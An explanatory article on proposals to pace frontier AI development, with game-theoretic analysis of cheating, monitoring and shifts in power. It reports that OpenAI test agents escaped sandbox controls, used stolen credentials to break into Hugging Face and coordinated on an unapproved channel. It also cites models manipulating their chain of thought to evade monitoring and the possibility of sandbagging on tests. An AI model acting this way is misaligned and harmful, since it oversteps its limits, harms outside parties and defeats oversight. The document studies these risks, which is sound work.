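# Jointly agreed pacing rules for frontier AI development

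## What a pacing rule is and how the idea reached the AI companies

A pacing rule is an agreed limit on how fast several parties may advance their most capable AI systems, including any conditions for moving on. Each party accepts the limit because the others do. The parties can be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, or states, chiefly the United States and China. The limit applies at the frontier, the highest level of capability yet reached. A company or state project working at or near that level is a frontier developer. By early December 2026 the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed such rules, but the developers had not agreed on one.

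The word "pacing" spread in the summer of 2026, and people use it loosely. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft regulations from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers a workable definition: moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that the purpose is to give developers enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have, without halting training.

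Developers build a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets the model tasks and rewards good outputs. Both stages use compute, as does inference, the running of a finished model for its users. Compute is computing work, counted in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) attributes progress mainly to growth in compute. He says AI grows more intelligent as developers scale it to larger computers, and better algorithms tend to come with access to those computers. That makes compute an obvious thing to limit.

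Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems designing and building their own successors. In its full form, they would do this without human direction. People still choose most of the research directions. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expect that if AI systems took over that work too, the pace of AI development would depend entirely on compute and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. A rule that capped only the size of training runs could then miss much of the acceleration, and several of the 2026 proposals directly target AI-led research.

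### Measures that resemble a pacing rule

A developer can slow down without anyone's consent, but Anthropic thinks a unilateral pause mostly changes who is in front. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries in September 2026, saying that the United States cannot pause because China will not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This is a serious objection to a unilateral slowdown, but it applies to an agreed rule only if China refuses to join, or joins and cheats.

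Safety standards also differ from pacing rules, because they set out which precautions developers should take but leave the speed of development to them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) compares shared standards among the leading labs to building codes and fire standards. A standard becomes a pacing rule when failing it stops a developer from going further. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines US legislation that contains both kinds of measure. Its "speed limits" against full recursive self-improvement and its provisions for pacing the frontier are pacing rules, while its requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company) are safety standards.

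A permanent ban differs from a pacing rule because it never allows a next step. The nearest well-known proposal to such a ban is a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk. The letter called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and more than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety. The prohibition is not strictly permanent, since the signers would lift it once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. But it sets no pace, because developers could advance as fast as they liked short of superintelligence.

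Export controls, unlike jointly agreed pacing rules, slow a rival without its consent. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which has not agreed to the limits and receives nothing in return. The two approaches can be combined. Amodei, for example, wants Washington to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping the controls in place.

### The parts of a rule

Anthropic notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A complete pacing rule needs somewhat more. It names the quantity it limits, such as compute or a test score, and sets the limit. It has a trigger, which brings the limit into force, and a condition for moving on, which tells the parties when they may go further. Without that condition, the rule is hard to tell from a ban. Somebody has to judge whether the trigger and the condition have been met,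 or each party will decide for itself. The parties also need a way to check on one another, and a breach has to have consequences for the offender.

Two proposals, one early in the debate and one recent, show how much the parts of a pacing rule can vary. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new international organisation. Three years later, the AI Futures Project drafted a rule on how companies may divide their compute. The group wrote it as US regulation but considers it promising for international use too.

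| Part | OpenAI, 2023 | AI Futures Project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | Growth of capability at the frontier | Shares of each company's compute |
| Limit | A yearly rate, with no figure | For example, at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for openly published safety research |
| Trigger | None | In the group's modelling, AI that fully automates software engineering |
| Condition for moving on | None needed: growth continues at the capped rate | The government adjusts the shares as it measures capabilities |
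| Judge | An international authority | The US government |
| Means of checking | Inspections, audits, tracking of compute and energy use | Auditors with extensive internal access, interviews with whistleblowers |
| Cost of breach | Not stated | Harsh penalties, not specified |

Both give little detail on what happens to a company that breaks the rule. The table also shows how much the rest of a rule depends on the quantity it limits. An auditor with access to a company's records can count shares of compute. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but a developer could train a model to underperform on it. The AI Futures Project regards all such quantities as stand-ins for risk, and proposes limiting risk itself as another option: a company might have to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month, as estimated by independent assessors. Of the options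 listed, this is the closest to what people care about, but it also leaves the most discretion to whoever judges compliance. The group warns that a hostile government could use that discretion against a company it disliked.

### From an ignored letter to company policy

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the best-known early call for a pause, an open letter asking labs to halt frontier development for six months, but no lab did. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* lists Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the signers.

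OpenAI's essay on superintelligence followed on 22 May 2023. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed the yearly growth limit as one of several ways to coordinate; another was a joint project under major governments. They thought stopping development was unrealistic because it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. The idea was then mostly absent from the company's public writing until November 2025, when OpenAI again raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement.

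On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism that would give labs the option to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described it as the first frontier lab to do so explicitly. Anthropic expected to slow or temporarily pause if developers had systems to verify one another's restraint and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. It conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The following week, Gizmodo reported, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed.

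Employees followed on 28 July, when more than 1,200 people at frontier companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) reproduces the text and a count showing that roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and their companies endorsed the statement. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

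That restraint broadened support but hid disagreement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* includes comments from some of the signers. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer that the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the signers were playing down the danger.

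In September, research and business heads at the two leading labs went further in their own names. In an essay of 6 September, Pachocki judged that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars, and wanted governments or outside auditors to enforce those bars.

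Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September and set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can verify its commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support.
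3. The United States and other democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not come strictly in that order. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, posted "Dario is right", and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei could cite a White House accord that advocated similar steps across the industry.

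The limit that OpenAI suggested in 2023 was a yearly growth rate, which would set the speed of development without requiring developers to stop at any point. Pachocki wants to see safety bars widely mandated. Developers would have to stop at each bar until they cleared it, so their speed would depend on how long that took.

### Faster AI-led research and the Hugging Face incident

Amodei says he changed course in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

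Much of the evidence for the speed-up comes from the developers' own records. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A narrower test, in which the company has each new Claude model make a small training program run faster, may be more informative. The average speed-up on this test rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. When the agents succeeded at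 a job of four to eight hours, a person had still stepped in at least once in most cases.

These numbers show that AI now does a large share of the labour in AI research. Fist and Khan, policy analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, say it is unclear whether models are improving faster as a result. They note that an independent index of capabilities from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. That reading predates OpenAI's September release of GPT-6 Astra, which Axios said made major gains across science, coding and cybersecurity.

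The attack took place in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced and with controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to The Decoder, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in caching software, gained higher privileges and reached a machine with an internet connection. They identified Hugging Face, which runs a digital repository of AI technology, as a possible source of the test's solutions, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into its production systems. Nolan reports that Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without outside help, days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were the cause.

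OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and Altman called it a significant security incident, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, not the one or two that earlier accounts had suggested. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI attributed the episode primarily to an internal research model in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company paused some of its training in response.

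Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. Amodei worries about more capable agents doing the same thing, and thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He is extrapolating from what METR and OpenAI documented, which is that agents coordinated at scale against their developer's intentions and that an outside company noticed the break-in first. The model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pacing rule that applied only to products would not have covered it.

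### The argument over buying time

Slowing down is useful only if people use the time, which is why Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, and that the delay would also leave more time for public deliberation.

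One reason for urgency, according to Pachocki, is that OpenAI's main check on its models is becoming less reliable. That check has been to read their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. If capabilities keep improving faster than monitoring, developers will know less about each new model than about the one before.

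If, as Amodei argues, time with capable models is worth more than time with weak ones, a slowdown should come late. The AI Futures Project reaches the same conclusion, and criticises its own proposal for fixed compute shares because most of the delay would fall at relatively low levels of capability. But the preparations cannot wait, because, as Anthropic points out, the verification regimes for earlier arms treaties and the trust behind them took decades to build.

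The most obvious objection to pacing is that it delays the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this seriously. His essay for pacing opens with a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Fist and Khan agree that slowing AI would be a drastic step, but they doubt that a narrow rule would delay the benefits so much. If developers had to limit the automation of AI research, they could move staff and compute into applying existing models in medicine and elsewhere. How much this would make up for the delay depends on whether today's models are good enough to help find the cures or much better ones are needed, which nobody knows yet.

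Pachocki sees the need to protect people against other AI as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds this reasoning circular, since the remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI. An agreed rule would ease the problem, because if every frontier developer slows, the best models available to attackers also improve more slowly. But any developer outside the agreement can still catch up with the defenders.

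Capability may also be the wrong thing to slow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, whose effects arrive only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and they emphasise making society resilient. Even Anthropic expects that bottlenecks outside the laboratory would set the pace of change that most people feel, however fast the models improved. The Hugging Face incident offers evidence both for and against this view. The harm came directly from a laboratory, without any organisation having to adopt the technology first. But the target's strong defences ended the intrusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour that kind of protection. Their argument is strongest for harms that spread through ordinary use, such as disruption to jobs, and weaker for models that escape during testing.

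The companies may also have commercial motives for supporting pacing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before its call in June. Fortune (2026) also pointed out the timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports pacing but objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and drawing others into the race. Some of those who raised the alarm had less to gain, such as Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who quit in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

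Lobbying is better evidence of a company's good faith than essays are. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told followers to watch what technology companies pay their lobbyists to do, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. A pacing rule would need such audits, among other checks, to verify compliance.

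## Why rivals break agreements, and how slower change can keep them

Two rivals can both want a slowdown and still fail to keep one, for two separate reasons. First, each is tempted to cheat, because it does best if only the other slows down. This would be true even if their relative strength never changed. Second, their relative strength can shift. A party that expects to be stronger next year cannot credibly promise to honour terms it accepted while weak, and a party that expects to decline may prefer to act while it still can. This would cause trouble even if nobody could cheat in secret. Audits help directly against cheating but help less against shifting power, where the speed of the change matters more.

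### The temptation to cheat

Suppose two frontier developers have agreed to slow down, and in each period each one either keeps the rule or breaks it. If both keep it, each gets R, and if both break it and race, each gets P. If only one breaks it (defects), the defector gets T and the other gets the worst outcome of all. When T is greater than R, and R is greater than P, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) relates this to the security dilemma between states, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, and no higher authority can enforce the deal they would all prefer.

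When rivals interact repeatedly, each can keep the rule for as long as the other does and go back to racing once it catches the other defecting. A party that defects therefore risks losing the other's future cooperation. The folk theorem in game theory shows that such threats can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough and detect and punish defection well enough, even if they cannot observe every action.

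Detection takes time, though, and the defector profits in the meantime. Let δ be the weight that a party puts on the next period compared with this one, so that with δ = 0.9 a payoff next period counts for 90% of the same payoff now. Keeping the rule for ever is then worth R/(1 − δ). A party that cheats and stays hidden for k periods collects T in each of them and P in every period afterwards, which is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule is at least as good as cheating when

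δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right-hand side rises with the gain from cheating and falls as racing gets worse, while the left-hand side falls with each period of delay. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) derives the same dependence in a more general setting, where players must infer cheating from statistical evidence. Its patience condition also includes the weight on the next period, raised to the power of the longest time a deviation may go unnoticed.

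Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, cooperation holds if the detection lag is at most six periods. Keeping the rule is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six periods and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven.

A party with T = 6, R = 3 and P = 2 gains more from cheating and has less to fear from a race, as a developer that felt sure of winning might. The right-hand side is now 0.75, and the party will cheat unless its rival can detect a breach within two periods. Inspectors could take up to six periods to catch the other party, but a common standard would have to require detection within two.

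Patience, δ, includes the chance that the contest continues. If each period brought a 20% chance that someone would finish the race for good, δ could not exceed 0.8, and even the first party would tolerate a detection lag of only three periods. An agreement made when the end of the race is thought to be near therefore needs faster detection than the same agreement made earlier.

The formula assumes that the cheat, once discovered, falls back to P. That assumption fails if cheating yields a decisive lead, because the victim can then no longer punish the cheat. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Expecting to meet many more times does not help them, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead and cannot retaliate. A secret programme that produced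 an overwhelming military or cyber advantage would put AI rivals in the same position, and no value of δ would save the agreement.

Between a harmless head start and a decisive one there is a period in which the victim can still respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around this response window. Two countries pause their capability research, either can secretly resume, and monitoring turns up evidence of a breach at a rate of m findings per month. If the finding comes within the window of w months, the other country restarts and both end up racing. In the letters used here, monitoring deters a breach when

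m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed. In Gan's example, a 12-month window requires about 0.032 findings per month, which gives a 32% chance of catching a breach in time. This surprisingly low chance is enough to deter cheating only because the expected loss cancels the expected gain. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so anyone who regards a single breakout as intolerable would want much more monitoring than deterrence needs.

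The threat to resume racing must also be credible. A country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to stay paused and fall behind if racing is dangerous enough. When Gan's model uses risks from a pessimistic scenario, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. This is a problem for advocates of pacing, because the more dangerous they believe a race to be, the harder it is to believe that a country would resume racing to punish a breach, even though an agreement would be worth more.

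### What rivals know about each other

The danger of a race depends on how much the racers neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

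Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises, and improves as skill counts for more relative to risk-taking.

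If every team knows every other team's capability, safety levels depend on the capability gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's. It no longer wants to once the leader's own safety is down to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. Two teams that know they are almost equally capable therefore take almost no precautions.

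The formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, ignorance is always the safest state. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, but it can be more dangerous in other conditions. Complete ignorance is hardly possible for today's frontier developers, which publish test scores and can try out one another's released models. The practical question is how much more open they should be, and a pacing rule that let inspectors compare the parties' progress would make them much more open.

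The danger of openness depends heavily on the assumption that the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption, so that a better performance only raises the chance of winning. They call the size of this effect the decisiveness of the race. States that learn about a rival may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon caution. The calming effect prevails unless decisiveness is high, so public information is usually less risky than private information. In a highly decisive race, openness is again more dangerous. A hidden breach in such a race also leaves nobody able to punish it, so checks on compliance would be most necessary where news of a rival's progress is most dangerous.

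Evidence on how laggards behave is thin. Using another model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard which is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Human players seem less restrained. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the game would end. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a ministry or a boardroom, but the result suggests that a rule which leaves one party visibly behind puts pressure on that party to be less cautious.

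*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability in its own system. Publishing the proof lets defenders patch the weakness, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has pulled ahead, and the competitor may speed up in response. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. Paying them to report brings more warnings but, in part of the model's range, also makes each warning more likely to speed up a competitor. Yet when a laboratory's only reason to speak is to reduce an accident risk that it shares, voluntary warnings still lower the expected risk. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce how often public warnings cause competitors to speed up. For a pacing rule, this favours arrangements in which inspectors check whether each party is within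 the limit and rivals learn little beyond the result.

### Shifting power

When the balance of power shifts, agreements can collapse even between parties that observe everything and understand each other perfectly. The basic puzzle is why wars happen at all, since fighting destroys things both sides value and there should always be some settlement both would prefer. Fearon gives two main explanations that do not rely on irrational leaders. States may hide or exaggerate their strength, which leads to miscalculation. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one will later have reason to break it and cannot credibly promise otherwise.

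Preventive war is Fearon's leading case of a commitment problem. A declining state attacks a rising one while it is still the stronger of the two. In Fearon's analysis, it does so because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack, as the usual account holds. The rising state would like to avoid the war by promising moderation, but the promise isn't credible because both sides know it will be able to insist on better terms once it is strong. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism links preventive war with surprise attacks and with conflicts over territory that is itself a source of strength. In each case, large and rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down.

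A small example shows why speed matters. Two parties divide a prize worth 1 in every period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. Either party can stop bargaining and fight. The winner then takes the entire prize from then on, and each side loses 0.5 once. Between states, the fight could be a war or a campaign of sabotage; between companies, it could be the end of an agreement and an all-out race. The weaker but rising party has a 0.4 probability of winning today and 0.7 later. Its declining rival proposes how to divide the prize.

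If the decliner fights at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.5, or 5.5, and the riser can expect 3.5. Together that is 9, so peace leaves an extra 1 to share. Today, both would prefer a permanent 60:40 split, which gives them 6 and 4. But once the riser's chance of winning reaches 0.7, it can expect 6.5 from fighting and will no longer settle for 4.

The value of peace comes from working backwards. Write p for the riser's chance of winning in a given period and V for everything it can expect from that period on. The riser will not accept less than it could get by fighting now, which is 10p − 0.5. Nor can its total fall below 0.9 times what it will have next period, because the decliner can keep all of today's prize for itself but cannot take away the riser's future strength. So

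V = max(10p − 0.5, 0.9 × V in the next period)

and the decliner, if it keeps the peace, gets the remaining 10 − V.

When p has settled at 0.7, V is 6.5. If p jumps there in a single step, V in the period before is 5.85, since that is larger than the riser's fighting value of 3.5, and the decliner gets 4.15. If p rises in three equal steps, through 0.5 and 0.6, then V, working back from the end, is 6.5, 5.85, 5.265 and 4.74, so the decliner gets 5.26 at the start. With ten steps of 0.03, the riser's fighting value is the larger of the two figures in every period, so V at the start is only 3.5 and the decliner gets 6.5.

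| Path of p from 0.4 to 0.7 | V next period | V now | Decliner's total in peace | Decliner's total from fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 6.50 | 5.85 | 4.15 | 5.50 | Conflict |
| Three equal steps | 5.27 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 5.50 | Conflict |
| Ten equal steps | 3.80 | 3.50 | 6.50 | 5.50 | Peace |

Only the slowest of these paths is peaceful, although the riser ends up equally strong on all of them. Slow change works because the riser can offset its later gains by accepting a smaller share early on. On the ten-step path, it accepts 8% of the prize at first, and its share then grows by three percentage points a period. When the change comes all at once, even giving up its whole share for the one period before the jump would not be enough. This example does not need ten steps, since four equal steps would leave the decliner about 5.74.

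Powell's general condition for breakdown is that the discounted rise in what one side can secure by force from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that peace would save. In the one-step case, the rise is 0.9 × 6.5 − 3.5, or 2.35, against a surplus of 1. On the three-step path, no single rise in the riser's fighting value is that large, but the decliner looks ahead to all of them together and still fights.

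The result holds whichever party makes the offers, but the safe speed of change depends on which one does. In Fearon's own version, the rising party makes the demands and keeps the surplus from peace. With the same numbers, making the change in a single step would leave the declining party only 3.25, and keeping the peace would require six equal steps instead of four.

Fearon's example is July 1914. German leaders accepted a serious risk of general war partly because Russia's army was growing, and a stronger Russia could press Germany's ally Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and fear of decline made them more willing to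 gamble.

The country gaining power may already be the stronger one. Patell and Guest (2026) worry about this case in *Demonstrating Restraint*, and ask how the United States could reassure other states that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. A promise made today would have to hold even after the country that made it became far less constrained, when sums of money that look large now may look trivial. The country could try to bind itself, for instance with public pledges that would be embarrassing to break. But the embarrassment would have to outweigh everything an aggressive government might hope to gain, and voters might not punish leaders for deceiving a foreign adversary. Governments also change, and a new one may not keep a promise that its predecessor made sincerely.

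Researchers disagree about whether AI could lead to preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state on the verge of superintelligence and finds a significant risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists reasons for doubt: policymakers may dismiss the idea as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It also allows that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Patell and Guest add another reason to doubt that war would follow. Rivals are unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that it would abuse it, and the less certain they are, the less reassurance they need.

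A pacing rule can fail without war if the declining party refuses to sign, or leaves early and races while it is ahead.

### The bargain over a shared AI

Joint development may offer a way out of the race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and agreeing on common aims, because fewer teams and less enmity both increase safety in their model. But partners still have to agree on what the AI should serve, and shifts in power between them can undermine that agreement.

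Suppose that two parties run one advanced AI together and divide its useful work 60:40. The larger partner gets more because it has better hardware and would probably win a contest if they separated. Then the smaller partner starts building its own data centres, and within a period it could run a system that made it the favourite. This improves the smaller partner's alternative to the shared AI, although the shared AI itself has not changed. The smaller partner will soon be able to ask for 65% of the work instead of 40%, and to leave if refused. With the numbers used above, the larger partner gets 5.5 by breaking up the project today and 4.15 by staying, even if the AI works only for the larger partner until then.

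Building the 60:40 split permanently into the AI would not solve this, because the smaller partner could still leave and build another AI. A promise about the shared AI is therefore only as reliable as the limits on building a rival to it. The partners could pool all their advanced hardware so that neither had much to leave with, but then whoever physically controlled the data centres could break the agreement. Alternatively, the smaller partner could expand gradually, with the division of the AI's work changing a little at each stage. The larger partner would eventually lose its advantage, but no single stage would give it reason to break up the project.

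### A pacing rule is a bargain too

An obvious objection is that this argument is circular. A pacing rule is the riser's promise to grow slowly. If the riser cannot credibly promise to moderate its demands once it is strong, it is hard to see why anyone should believe its promise to grow slowly.

To test the objection with the same example, suppose the parties have agreed on the ten-step path, and the riser considers breaking the rule by sprinting to a 0.7 chance of winning by the next period. A successful sprint would be worth at least 5.85 to the riser. The decliner cannot match that with concessions, because it would rather fight than leave the riser more than 4.5. But if the decliner can see the sprint begin, it can fight at once, while the riser's chance is still 0.4. The riser then gets 3.5, no more than it would have had by keeping the rule. A small concession from the decliner makes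 keeping the rule strictly better for the riser.

A rising side's promise to grow slowly is easier to believe than a promise to make moderate demands later. The rising side would have to break the first promise while it is still weak and its rival can respond, but it would break the second when it is already strong.

The protection is incomplete. The decliner would tolerate a mild breach, since it prefers peace to fighting on a four-step path as well as a ten-step one, and the riser could exploit that. The threat also weakens as the riser grows. Once p reaches 0.55, fighting is worth 4 to the decliner and accepting a sprint is worth 4.15, so it would accept the sprint. The riser might then take more than the rule allowed, but the parties would still be at peace. A decliner that foresaw this would have no reason to attack at the outset.

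All of that depends on the decliner seeing the acceleration before it is complete. If the riser can accelerate in secret, the decliner has to expect it and is back to comparing 4.15 with 5.5, so the same circle repeats. A pacing rule therefore escapes the objection only as far as the parties can detect acceleration in time to act on it.

Outside enforcement would avoid this circular problem more directly. Fearon's gunslingers could live in peace if the town had an effective sheriff. Companies in one country have a government above them, which could hold them all to a common limit even as their relative positions changed. In the example, a penalty of more than 2.5 for the rising side would be enough to preserve the original 60:40 split. States have no such authority above them, and a government that sees its companies as part of a contest with another country may not want to restrain the leader.

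Agreements built from small reciprocal steps need no outside enforcer. Each party gives up or gains a little, checks that the other has done its part, and then takes the next step. An earlier model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, gives this some theoretical support. In the model, two states bargain over territory that itself confers military strength, so each concession invites further demands. The states still never fight, even before the first concession, as long as small concessions produce only small changes in strength.

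Agreements are harder to keep when the territory includes a mountain pass or river whose control suddenly tips the balance of power. In Powell's modified version, where fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, it takes a jump of at least d/(1 − d) in the chance of winning to make war certain. If fighting destroyed a tenth of the prize, that would be about 11 percentage points. AI development may contain a similar jump. Under full recursive self-improvement, a small further step could bring a large shift in power, and no schedule of equal steps in spending or model size would make that shift gradual. Nobody knows whether power would shift smoothly at that stage, so a cautious rule would use smaller steps as the parties approached full automation of AI research.

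Fearon also points out that a rising state may want to limit the sources of its own strength to avoid being attacked. The limit can reassure a rival only if the rival can see it, which is the argument for rules about observable inputs such as chips and data centres. These take time to build and give warning before they produce a more capable system. Better algorithms give much less warning, so a party could respect every limit on hardware and still surprise its rival, whatever inspection methods the agreement included.

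Inputs also matter when capability stands still. Gan considers a leader and a follower six months behind, both of which stop capability research while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The visible gap between them does not change, but a follower that cheats later in the pause has more computing power and catches up sooner. It takes 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. In Powell's theory, a shift in what each side could win by fighting undermines a bargain. Here the shift is a growing ability to break out of the pause, which does not show in the capability gap.

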